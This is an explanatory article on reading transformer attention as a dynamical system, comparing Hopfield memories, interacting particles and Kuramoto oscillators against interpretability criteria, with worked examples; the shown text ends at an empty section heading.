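# Can dynamical-systems reformulations of attention make transformers more interpretable?

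## Attention, depth as time, and four tests of an explanation

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Tokens exchange information only through an operation called attention.

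Under suitable assumptions, attention can be written as the retrieval rule of a Hopfield network (a classic model of associative memory), as the motion of particles that attract one another, or as a set of oscillators that synchronize. Each of these is a dynamical system, which consists of a state and a rule for how the state changes over time. Mathematicians know a great deal about such systems. Whether that knowledge carries over to trained language models depends on how attention works in detail and on what we count as an explanation.

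### What a layer does

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) used Pythia-410M, a small open language model from the research group EleutherAI, in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*. The model has 24 layers and represents each token by a vector of 1,024 numbers, called the *token state*. Each layer computes something from the token states and adds the result to them without overwriting them, so the state at any depth is the original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream* and think of it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

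Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of several *heads* that work in parallel, 16 of them in Pythia-410M. To update token i, a head multiplies the state xᵢ by a learned matrix Q, which gives a *query*, and multiplies every token's state xⱼ by a second matrix K, which gives the *keys*. The dot product of query i and key j is a score, and it is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies each state by a third matrix, V, to get the *values*, and sums the values in proportion to the weights. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, writes the operation in this form:

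Attention(X)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = exp(β Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ) / Σₘ exp(β Qxᵢ · Kxₘ)

X stands for all the token states together. When the weight Aᵢⱼ is large, token i *attends to* token j.

The factor β is the *inverse temperature*, and it sets how sharply the weights concentrate. If there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, each gets half the weight at β = 0. At β = 1 the split is 73 to 27, and at β = 5 the first token gets more than 99%. Language models normally fix β at one over the square root of the head's dimension, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the formula in this form. For Pythia-410M, whose heads have 64 dimensions, β is one eighth. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling Q has the same effect as doubling β, and training can change Q.

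A language model has to predict each token from the earlier ones alone, so a *causal mask* removes all later tokens from the sum. Influence therefore runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, and no other token can affect the first. This matters for the analogies with physics, where particles and oscillators usually act on each other. Rigollet leaves the mask out of the analysis but notes that masked attention shows closely related behaviour.

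In most current models, a *normalisation* step also rescales the states to a standard size before a block processes them. Rigollet idealises this step by placing every token state on the surface of a sphere.

The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. In most models this block receives the state after attention has updated it, whereas in Pythia both blocks receive the same state. Feed-forward blocks have been hard to analyze. Elhage and colleagues set them aside for most of their paper, which they called a major weakness, and Rigollet's simplified equations also omit them.

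A head is much easier to read when its score Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ is rewritten as xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ, which shows that Q and K matter only through their product. This product, the *QK matrix*, determines which tokens attend to which. In a model with several heads, each head's result also passes through an output matrix O before it joins the residual stream, so V and O matter only through their product too. That product, the *OV matrix* or value matrix, determines what an attended token contributes. (In Rigollet's formula, the single matrix V does this.) *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts early studies that found heads linking a pronoun such as "her" to a noun such as "lawyer". In such a head, the QK matrix produces the high score for the pair, and the OV matrix determines what information about the lawyer is added to the state of "her".

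Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which a model runs once to record all its attention weights, then runs again with those weights frozen. If the model has no feed-forward blocks, its output on the second run is a linear function of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that newer models typically encode word order by rotating queries and keys according to position. The attention score then also depends on the distance between two tokens, so one fixed QK matrix no longer captures it exactly.

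### Depth read as time

For all tokens at once, the residual sum reads

X(k+1) = X(k) + Fₖ(X(k)),

where X(k) holds the token states that enter layer k and Fₖ is everything that layer k adds. Anyone who has simulated a planet's orbit will recognise the form. The simplest such program, Euler's method, takes the old position, adds the velocity times a short time step, and repeats. If one treats the layer number as a clock and Fₖ as a velocity, a pass through the transformer becomes a simulation of something that moves. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) traces this reading to work by Ruthotto and Haber on residual networks, an earlier family with the same additive design. It credits Jacobs and colleagues with the name "Dynamical Interpretability", which they coined in 2026 for a study of vision transformers.

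This reading borrows terms from dynamical systems. A marble dropped into an empty egg carton rolls about, loses speed to friction and comes to rest in one of the hollows. That resting state is a *fixed point*, a state that the dynamics leaves unchanged. It is also an *attractor*, because a marble that starts nearby ends up there too. A marble balanced exactly on the ridge between two hollows is also at a fixed point, but not at an attractor, because the slightest nudge sends it away. As the marble moves, its total energy, from height and speed together, never rises. An *energy function* is any number, computed from the whole state, that never rises as the system evolves. With such a function, we can learn a lot about where the system can end up without following its path.

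This vocabulary has been useful for recurrent networks, which apply the same rule at every step. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) cites Hopfield's 1982 analysis of networks with attractor states and the 2013 work in which Sussillo and Barak interpreted trained recurrent networks by locating their fixed points. But a transformer has different weights in every layer, hence the subscript on Fₖ. It is as if someone swapped the egg carton for another after every short roll, so that a hollow in one could be a ridge in the next, and ended the game after 24 swaps.

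Nishikawa and colleagues treat the whole sequence as the state, so a text of 100 tokens in Pythia-410M is a single point with 102,400 coordinates. In dynamical systems, a basin is the region from which a system runs to a given attractor. They instead define a basin as a set of states associated with the same output, relative to the remaining layers, and state that these are not attractor basins in the strict sense.

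The size of the steps also matters, because most theorems about attention concern a differential equation in continuous time. A stack of layers follows such an equation only if each layer changes the state a little and neighbouring layers do similar things. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, worked out when this holds. They divided each layer's contribution by the number of layers N, which ordinary networks do not do, and even then the gap between network and equation need not shrink as N grows. In their counterexample, the weight alternates between +1 and −1 from layer to layer, and each layer adds the square of its weight, divided by N. Starting at 0, the network ends at 1, whereas a continuous version ends at one third because its weight must pass through zero each time it moves between +1 and −1.

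Sander and colleagues also proved that, in networks with linear layers, training keeps neighbouring weights close if they start close together and the initial error is small. In the experiments in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023), image classifiers could remain smooth across depth after training if all their layers began with identical weights, but not if they began with independent random weights. Some of the non-smooth networks were more accurate. Language models usually start with independent random weights, so these results are not encouraging for them, though neither paper tested a transformer that started this way.

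Some evidence, however, suggests that much of the change in token states between layers is gradual. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites findings that a linear map takes one layer's token states almost perfectly to the next layer's, and that researchers can delete many layers with little loss. This does not settle the matter, because a linear map can still make a large change, such as a quarter turn. The differential equation only approximates the exact layer-by-layer equation, and researchers need to check that approximation for each model they study.

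### What would count as an explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks. They want to explain which parts of a model compute what, and to support the explanation with experiments. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires that an explanation refer to real parts of the network, trace a causal chain step by step and yield testable predictions. It also distinguishes an explanation that only reproduces the model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps match the model's own. Researchers usually test an explanation with an intervention, in which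 they switch off a head (*ablation*) or replace its output with one from another run (*patching*) and measure what changes. A *circuit* is a set of heads and neurons that such tests have linked to an identifiable computation.

Dynamical views of attention can face the same standard, in the form of four tests: prediction, location, intervention and added value.

A view passes the test of prediction if it states a fact about trained models before anyone has measured it. Fitting known results is easy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both looked valid. It distinguishes an explanation's fit to known data from its success on new data, and adds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one cannot easily adjust it when a result comes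 out wrong. Analogies with physics risk being too easy to vary, because someone can say after the fact that the particles attract if token states bunch together, or that the force changed sign if they spread out, without having predicted either result.

Location means saying which head, layer or token matters. Neuroscientists have already debated whether an explanation needs this kind of detail. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, held that a dynamical model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, replied that some models explain without meeting this requirement, namely *minimal models*, which show why many systems behave alike whatever their details. Ross has a point,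 and it applies to transformers too. A theorem might explain why deep stacks of attention in general push token states together without referring to any head. But it would not explain why a particular model finished a particular sentence as it did, which is usually what interpretability researchers want to know.

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) accepts this division of labour, leaving the question of "who" to circuit analysis and using its own method to study how the whole system moves. It is unclear how much the movement alone can reveal. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) builds on earlier work that used the displacement from layer to layer to judge whether an answer was correct, and concludes that this motion "under-determines the computation".

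To pass the test of intervention, a view must name a change to the model and predict its effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, arrange evidence in three levels, from lowest to highest: correlations in recorded activity, the effects of deliberate edits, and claims about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence at one level does not justify claims at the level above, so a plot of token states drawing together with depth does not by itself show what the clustering does. Edits also need care, because causal claims based on them rest on assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims.

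Nishikawa and colleagues ran Pythia-410M normally up to a chosen layer, suppressed what attention adds from there on, and measured how much the predictions changed. The change was generally smaller when suppression began later, though it varied from token to token. Their account implies this decline, since attention should matter less once the state has settled in a basin. But suppressing attention in the last four layers removes far less of it than suppressing it in the last twenty, so almost any account of transformers would have predicted the same decline. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for their account over others, even though it intervenes directly on the model.

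The test of added value is a comparison with what attention weights and circuit analysis already reveal. Attention weights alone are a weak baseline. Kadem and Zheng review experiments in which very different attention patterns gave identical predictions, and others in which removing the most heavily attended tokens often changed little. Ablation is a stronger baseline, but they also note that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant. A view of the whole system might help in such cases. Sharkey and colleagues set the strictest standard, a fair comparison with relevant alternatives on real tasks that were not chosen to favor the method.

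An exact rewriting of the attention formula can fail all four tests. The formula holds for any matrices Q, K and V, including the random ones a model has before training. Any exact rewriting is therefore equally true of trained and untrained networks, and cannot by itself show what a model learned in training.

The split into QK and OV matrices is also only an identity, but Elhage and colleagues learned something by applying it to small trained models with a single attention layer and no feed-forward blocks. Suppose one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. The QK matrix makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV matrix then promotes "mind" and "bay" whichever word attended. So the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found errors of this kind, which the attention weights alone would not have shown. The explanation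 can also be tested by removing the head, which should make all four phrases less likely. These results required putting trained weights into the algebra, and a Hopfield energy or a particle equation would need the same step.

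## Attention as retrieval from a Hopfield memory

In 1982, John Hopfield proposed a model of memory that works much like a marble in an egg carton. Each hollow is a memory, the marble's starting point is a partial or damaged cue, and recall is the roll to the bottom. Because the network finds a memory from part of its content rather than from an address, researchers call it an *associative memory*. Later changes to its energy function, which corresponds to the shape of the carton, led in 2020 to a recall formula that matches attention.

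### From binary units to dense memories

The original network has d units, each of which is either +1 or −1. A stored pattern m is a list of d such values, and so is the current state s. For N stored patterns the energy is

E(s) = −½ Σᵢ (mᵢ · s)²

The dot product mᵢ · s measures the overlap between the pattern and the state. It equals d when they match and is usually around √d in size when they are unrelated. To recall a pattern, the network updates one unit at a time, giving it whichever sign makes the energy lower. The energy never rises and there are finitely many states, so the network must eventually stop.

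In *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, Dehghani (2026) simulated a network of 400 units that stored 18 random patterns. Starting from one pattern with 28% of its units flipped, the network recovered the pattern completely. The network is guaranteed to stop changing only if connections between units are equally strong in both directions and the units update one at a time. If they all update at once, the network can alternate forever between two states.

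A classical Hopfield network with d units can store only about 0.138d random patterns, or 55 for 400 units, even if one tolerates some wrong units. Beyond that limit, the energy landscape still has minima, but they no longer match the stored patterns. False memories also exist below the limit, such as the state in which each unit takes the majority value of three stored patterns.

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the limit to the square in the energy, which grows so slowly that many patterns with small overlaps can together outweigh the one that matches. They replaced the square with a steeper function, such as the nth power of the overlap. Flipping one unit of a stored pattern then raises the energy by about 2n·dⁿ⁻¹, while the noise from the other patterns grows only as the square root of N·dⁿ⁻¹. The noise stays below this increase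 until N reaches some multiple of dⁿ⁻¹, so capacity is proportional to d in the classical case (n = 2) and to d² for n = 3. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, proved this scaling and showed that with an exponential function, capacity grows exponentially in d.

Steepness also changes what the network computes. When Krotov and Hopfield trained such memories on handwritten digits, the patterns learned at low powers worked like features, and several contributed to each decision. At high powers, the patterns looked like whole digits, and the best match dominated. Attention has a similar range, set by β.

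### The energy whose update is attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to patterns and states with continuous values. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the stored patterns m₁ to m_N, and let ξ be the current state. Their energy is

E(ξ) = −lse(β, Xᵀξ) + ½ ξᵀξ + constant,

where lse(β, Xᵀξ) = (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β mᵢ · ξ)

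The log-sum-exp function, lse, is a smooth version of the maximum. At large β it nearly equals the largest overlap, so the first term makes the energy low when the state matches at least one pattern well. The quadratic term keeps the state from growing without limit.

The update comes from the slope of this energy. Differentiating lse with respect to ξ gives a sum of the patterns, each weighted by its share of the exponentials, and those shares are exactly the softmax:

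∇lse = Xp, where p = softmax(β Xᵀξ)

The quadratic term contributes ξ, so ∇E = ξ − Xp. At a fixed point the slope is zero and ξ = Xp. The update simply takes the right-hand side as the next state:

ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

This is also a gradient-descent step of size 1, because ξ − (ξ − Xp) = Xp. The step cannot raise the energy here, although a step that large could overshoot on many landscapes. The term −lse is concave, so it never rises above its tangent at the current state. Replacing −lse with this tangent gives a quadratic bowl that touches E at the current state, lies on or above E everywhere else, and has its minimum at Xp. Moving to Xp cannot increase the bowl's value, and E is never higher than the bowl, so E cannot increase either. Ramsauer and colleagues used this argument, called the concave-convex procedure, to prove that the energy converges to its value at a stationary point,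 which is a minimum or a saddle.

To get attention, Ramsauer and colleagues take the keys Kxⱼ as the stored patterns and the query Qxᵢ as the state. One update then produces Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Kxⱼ, with the same weights Aᵢⱼ as in the attention formula. Because attention averages values rather than keys, they multiply the result by another matrix, which turns each key into a value, and then allow the combined matrix to be any V. On this reading, the value matrix reads out whatever is associated with the retrieved key.

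That last step weakens the analogy. The output no longer lies in the space of queries and keys, so applying the update again requires another matrix. Dehghani notes that if values differ from keys, attention is still a softmax lookup but does not necessarily decrease this energy. Keys also have far fewer dimensions than token states, so a value can contain information missing from its key. The match is exact for a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity.

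### Three patterns and a query

Suppose the memory holds the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the query is (0.8, 0.6), which is closest to the first. The overlaps are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8. At β = 1 the softmax turns them into weights of 0.495, 0.405 and 0.100, and the weighted sum of the patterns is about (0.40, 0.41). At β = 8 the first two weights are 0.832 and 0.168, and the third is almost zero.

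| β | After one step | After two steps | After many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.40, 0.41) | (0.22, 0.41) | (0, 0.44) |
| 8 | (0.83, 0.17) | (0.995, 0.005) | (0.9997, 0.0003) |

At β = 8, two updates bring the query very close to the first stored pattern, and the energy, leaving out its constant term, falls from −0.32 to −0.47 and then to −0.50. At β = 1, the energy has only one minimum, so repeated updates take every query to (0, 0.44) and erase the cue.

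Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed point: one near the average of all patterns, ones near a single pattern, and ones near the average of a group of similar patterns. They call the last kind *metastable states*. The term usually refers to states that last a long time but eventually change, whereas the update stays at these fixed points indefinitely.

Their capacity theorem concerns random patterns on a sphere. A pattern counts as stored if it has its own region in which every starting point converges to a single fixed point. With probability 1 − p, the memory can store at least √p · c^((d−1)/4) patterns, where c depends on d, p and the product of β and the squared length of the patterns. This bound is exponential in d but can still be small. For one of the paper's settings (d = 20, β = 1, radius 3√(d−1), p = 0.001), c is about 3.15 and the formula guarantees only 7 patterns.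 With 64 dimensions, as in a head of Pythia-410M, and everything else unchanged, the guarantee rises to about 1.7 million. Lowering β to one eighth then brings it back to 7. These are lower bounds, and longer queries and keys in a trained model can compensate for a small β. Still, we can infer little about a head from the exponential bound until someone has measured those lengths.

Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, derived the same update from a network with two groups of neurons, one for features and one for memories, and noted that the network cannot store more patterns than it has memory neurons. In self-attention, each visible token supplies one pattern, so the number of patterns depends on the length of the text. The remaining capacity question is whether a head can single out each token. Capacity results for random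 points on a sphere do not directly apply, because the keys of real text are not distributed that way.

The theorem guarantees retrieval in one step only if the patterns are far apart. The *separation* Δ of a pattern is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. One update shrinks the distance to the fixed point by a factor that contains exp(−β(Δ − 2rM)), where M is the length of the longest pattern and r is the distance from the pattern to the query or to the fixed point, whichever is larger. A large β therefore makes this factor small only if r is below Δ/(2M). In the example, Δ and M are both 1 and the query is 0.63 away from the first pattern, so the theorem does not guarantee one-step retrieval at any β. Yet at β = 30 a single step would give that pattern more than 99% of the weight, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

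### One step per layer

A head computes this update once, and the next layer has different matrices. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) defines a memory as a minimum of the energy, which the network reaches by running until its state stops changing. The network can take more steps for a harder question, and its answer stays the same once it has settled. The paper points out that a transformer with 10 layers has to answer after 10 steps. Its design does not require the state to have settled by then.

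Another difference is that the Hopfield update replaces the state, while a transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream. Deleting the term ½ξᵀξ from the energy produces this addition, because a gradient step of size 1 on −lse alone gives ξ + Xp. But that term kept the state finite, so without it normalisation has to keep the state finite instead.

Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, worked out the discrete-time dynamics of the two-group network. They found that the new state is α times the old state plus (1 − α) times the attention output. Ordinary attention, without the residual connection, is the case where α = 0 and the memory neurons respond instantly. If the memory neurons respond more slowly, attention scores from earlier steps carry over into later ones, which does not happen in standard transformers.

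One step can be the right number, which is the best answer to the complaint about single steps. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) gave a model many clean samples from an unknown source and one noisy sample to denoise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and all the clean samples have the same length, then with enough samples the best estimate is their softmax average at β = 1/σ², which one attention step computes. They trained single attention layers from random weights on samples from flat subspaces, spheres and clusters. The layers came close to the lowest possible error, and their weight matrices came close to multiples of the identity. Each trained softmax layer therefore took one gradient step on an energy defined by the samples in its context.

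On this view, the blend at β = 1 in the three-pattern example is an optimal estimate rather than a failed retrieval. If the query is one of the three patterns, each equally likely, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, then (0.40, 0.41) is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Further updates make the estimate worse because they lead to (0, 0.44) whatever the query was. Smart and colleagues show a similar failure with samples on a circle, where repeated updates can move the estimate to a distant minimum.

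This justifies the single step but somewhat weakens the interpretation of attention as memory. The layer estimates something that may match none of the stored items, and the formula for the best estimate comes from probability theory, without using an energy function. Smart and colleagues also chose tasks that one layer can solve.

### When the stored patterns move

In the Hopfield model, the patterns are fixed while the state changes. In self-attention, every token supplies both a query and a key, so a layer that updates the token states also changes the patterns for the next layer. The proof that the energy never rises assumes that X is constant, so it no longer applies.

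Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, dealt with this by writing down one energy for all tokens together and deriving the architecture from it. For one head, with gᵢ as the normalised state of token i, the attention part is

E = −(1/β) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(β Qgᵢ · Kgⱼ), with j ≠ i

Each token appears in this energy in two roles. It is the query in its own term of the outer sum and a key in the terms of all the others. Moving downhill therefore changes its state by two sums:

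−∂E/∂gᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ QᵀK gⱼ + Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ KᵀQ gⱼ

The first sum is ordinary attention, except that the value matrix must equal the QK matrix, so a head cannot attend to a token for one reason and copy something else from it. The second sum, which ordinary transformers lack, pulls a token towards the tokens that attend to it, in proportion to how strongly they do. Hoover and colleagues stress that without this second sum, the energy is not guaranteed to fall when the block runs repeatedly.

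A language model with a causal mask could not use the second sum unchanged, because that sum would pass information from later tokens to earlier ones. One can still give each token its own energy and hold the keys fixed within a layer, but then the energy landscape changes before the next step.

The Energy Transformer runs a single block repeatedly until the token states settle, with a second Hopfield energy in place of the feed-forward block. It shows what a transformer would need to be a memory in the full sense. Standard transformers have neither the second sum nor the restriction on values. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) instead treats standard layers as energy updates, and presents this as a departure from modern Hopfield networks.

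### Exact retrieval needs a different softmax

Softmax gives every pattern some weight, so in the example the state settles at (0.9997, 0.0003) and never at (1, 0). *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) replaces softmax with functions, such as sparsemax, that can give a weight of exactly zero. With sparsemax, a single step retrieves a pattern exactly if the query's overlap with it is at least 1/β greater than with any other pattern. In the example this difference is 0.2. At β = 8 the threshold is 0.125, so sparsemax returns (1, 0). At β = 1 the threshold is 1, and sparsemax returns (0.6, 0.4), which drops the third pattern but still mixes the other two. Capacity remains exponential even when retrieval must be exact.

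*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper from the same group, writes the energy as a difference of two Fenchel-Young losses, which measure how well a set of scores fits a target. The classical, dense and softmax networks are special cases, and layer normalisation is included as a step after retrieval. So whether a head can retrieve exactly depends on a function that engineers choose before training. In a model with softmax attention, "this head retrieves a token" can mean at most that the token gets nearly all the weight.

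### What "retrieves a memory" adds to "takes a weighted average"

The attention formula shows, without any physics, that every head takes a weighted average. A defender of the Hopfield view can reply that this description takes the weights as given, while the memory view explains when they concentrate, based on β, the separation of the keys and the position of the query. The memory view also suggests experiments. A small change to the query of a sharply focused head should barely affect the output, but a larger change should switch the head to another token. Adding a token whose key nearly matches that of the retrieved token should make the head return a blend of the two. Ramsauer and colleagues used the theory to sort the heads of BERT, an early language model, by type of fixed point.

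These predictions are sensible, but they all follow from the scores and the softmax, without an energy function. The ratio of two attention weights is exp(β × the difference in scores). In the example, a difference of 0.2 at β = 8 gives a ratio of about 5, which matches the weights of 0.832 and 0.168. The same rule explains why small changes barely affect a focused head and why near-duplicates share the weight.

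The energy also describes which queries would reach the same fixed point if the update were repeated, and where that point is. A head that acts once never repeats the update, but this information would matter if several successive layers together behaved like repeated updates of one memory. The heads in those layers would need similar QK matrices, the keys would have to stay nearly constant, and the query would have to move towards one key, as it does in the second step at β = 8. Researchers could test this by moving a token state part of the way towards a different key and checking whether later layers move it back. The weighted-average description does not predict such a correction. Smart and colleagues leave open whether transformers with many layers work in this way.

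## Attention as moving particles and coupled oscillators

*A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats a transformer's tokens as particles that act on one another, since the tokens all change together. If each token has only two coordinates, the equations become a well-known model of synchronization, but this requires removing much of the transformer first.

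### From a layer to a system of particles

Geshkovski and colleagues start from a full layer and simplify it as follows.

1. They drop the feed-forward block. They call it critically important in applications but beyond their current methods.
2. They keep a single head. In Pythia-410M, 16 heads add their results together.
3. They leave out the causal mask, so every token attends to all tokens, including itself.
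4. They use the same Q, K and V in every layer. This holds for ALBERT, a language model that shares its weights across layers, but not for most models.
5. They place every token state on a sphere of radius 1. Real normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a trained factor, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. In the ALBERT model they examined, these factors are nearly equal, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008.
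6. They let the step from one layer to the next shrink to zero, which turns the layers into continuous time.
7. For most of their theorems, they set Q, K and V to the identity matrix.

Steps 5 and 6 together determine how a token can move. Suppose a layer adds a small vector h·a to a state x of length 1 and then rescales the result to length 1. The sum has a length of about 1 + h(x · a), and dividing by this length leaves approximately x + h(a − (x · a)x). The subtracted term is the part of a that points along x, which would only have made the state longer. Let P_x[a] = a − (x · a)x stand for what remains. Dividing the change by h and letting h go to zero gives the *self-attention* equation, or SA:

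xᵢ′ = P_xᵢ[ (1/Zᵢ) Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) xⱼ ], where Zᵢ = Σₖ exp(β xᵢ · xₖ)

The prime denotes the rate of change over time. Replacing Zᵢ by the number of tokens n gives a simpler variant, *unnormalised self-attention* or USA:

xᵢ′ = P_xᵢ[ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) xⱼ ]

The name refers to the attention weights, which no longer add up to one. The token states still have length 1.

This derivation rescales the residual stream itself after each layer, whereas many current models rescale only the copy that enters a block and let the stream grow. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) shows that state directions then follow the same velocity field, but at speeds that depend on the normalisation scheme. In a model that normalises before each block, a longer state turns more slowly, because the same addition changes its direction less. Since token states can differ in length, this changes their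 paths as well as their timing.

### An energy that the tokens climb

Under USA, the weight exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) is the same in both directions. This symmetry gives the system an interaction energy:

E = (1/(2βn²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ)

The velocity of each token is n times the gradient of E with respect to that token's position on the sphere. E therefore grows at the rate (1/n) Σᵢ |xᵢ′|², which is never negative. (With a minus sign in front, E is an energy function in the usual sense.)

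Ordinary attention already moves tokens in a direction that increases E here. It doesn't need the Energy Transformer's second sum, because a token's roles as query and as key produce identical sums. SA breaks this symmetry because Zᵢ differs between tokens, but dividing by Zᵢ instead of n changes only a token's speed, not its direction, so E still rises.

Geshkovski and colleagues extend the argument for SA to any symmetric QK matrix, as long as the value matrix equals the QK matrix. The Energy Transformer has the same restriction. When Q and K are the identity and V is minus the identity, the tokens repel each other and E falls. If the tokens attract each other, E is largest when they are all at the same point, which is why so much of the theory is about collapse.

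### On a circle

With two coordinates, each token state is a point on a circle, xᵢ = (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ), and can move only along the tangent (−sin θᵢ, cos θᵢ). The dot product of this tangent with xⱼ is sin(θⱼ − θᵢ), and the dot product of the two states is cos(θⱼ − θᵢ). Substituting both into USA gives

θᵢ′ = (1/n) Σⱼ exp(β cos(θⱼ − θᵢ)) sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The Kuramoto model, from 1975, describes oscillators such as metronomes on a board that can roll. Each has a phase θᵢ and a natural frequency ωᵢ, the rate at which it would run alone, and the others pull on it with coupling strength J:

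θᵢ′ = ωᵢ + (J/n) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

At β = 0 the exponential in the attention equation equals 1, and the equation reduces to the Kuramoto model with J = 1 and all frequencies zero. Attention then gives every token the same weight, so the match with Kuramoto's original equation is exact only for a head whose attention weights don't depend on what the tokens contain.

As β increases, the gap at which the pull is strongest shrinks from 90° at β = 0 to 52° at β = 1 and 20° at β = 8. At β = 8, the pull at 20° is about 630 times the pull at 90°. *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle* (2025) proves that tokens on the circle still end up together from almost every starting position whenever β is at least −0.16.

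### Two tokens

The effect of β is easiest to see with two tokens under SA. Let φ = θ₂ − θ₁ be the gap between them. Each token has a score of 1 with itself and cos φ with the other, so the weight it gives the other is

w = exp(β cos φ) / (exp β + exp(β cos φ))

A token's attention to itself moves it nowhere, because the projection removes that term, but it takes weight away from the other token. Each token therefore approaches the other at speed w sin φ, and the gap changes at the rate

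φ′ = −2w sin φ = −2 exp(β cos φ) sin φ / (exp β + exp(β cos φ))

| β | Weight on the other token at 90° | Time for the gap to shrink from 90° to 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 195 |

A real layer adds the full output of its blocks, which *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes as an Euler step of size 1. If one layer counts as one unit of time, two tokens at right angles would meet within a few layers at β = 1. At β = 8, the angle between them would shrink by only about one degree after 24 layers. These values of β apply to states of length 1 with identity weights, so they are not comparable with the value of one eighth in Pythia-410M.

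Once the tokens are close, the weight w is about one half and the gap shrinks at the rate φ′ ≈ −φ, almost regardless of β. Two tokens at exactly opposite points do not move, but the slightest displacement sends them towards each other.

### What carries over from oscillators

The phase of an oscillator corresponds to the direction of a token state. One angle specifies a direction on a circle, but a state with 1,024 coordinates needs 1,023 angles. *Kuramoto Attention* (Nunley, 2026) instead gives each token a set of phases. Coupling strength corresponds to the attention weight. It is constant in the Kuramoto model, while attention weights change as the tokens move, and under SA token i can pull on token j more strongly than j pulls on i.

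The *order parameter*, the length of the average of all the unit vectors, carries over most directly. It equals 1 when the vectors all point the same way and is close to 0 when they spread out evenly. Farid measured it at the input to each of GPT-2's 12 layers on 20 prompts. With random weights, it rose from 0.19 to 0.80, as the particle model predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The tokens already pointed in similar directions before any attention was applied, so a high order parameter is not evidence that attention synchronized them.

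Natural frequencies have no counterpart in SA or USA, and much of the Kuramoto model's interesting behavior depends on them. With two oscillators, the phase gap follows φ′ = (ω₂ − ω₁) − J sin φ. The oscillators lock at a constant, nonzero gap if their frequencies differ by less than J, and never lock if they differ by more. With many oscillators, synchrony appears only once J exceeds a threshold set by the spread of the frequencies. Tokens with identity weights have no such threshold, and two of them can settle only at a gap of 0° or 180°.

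A rotation shared by all tokens would not fill this role, because using coordinates that rotate with the tokens removes it. The role requires something that rotates different tokens at different rates even when they do not interact. The feed-forward block might do this, since it acts on each token separately, but the first simplification left it out.

### General weights can make tokens rotate or oscillate

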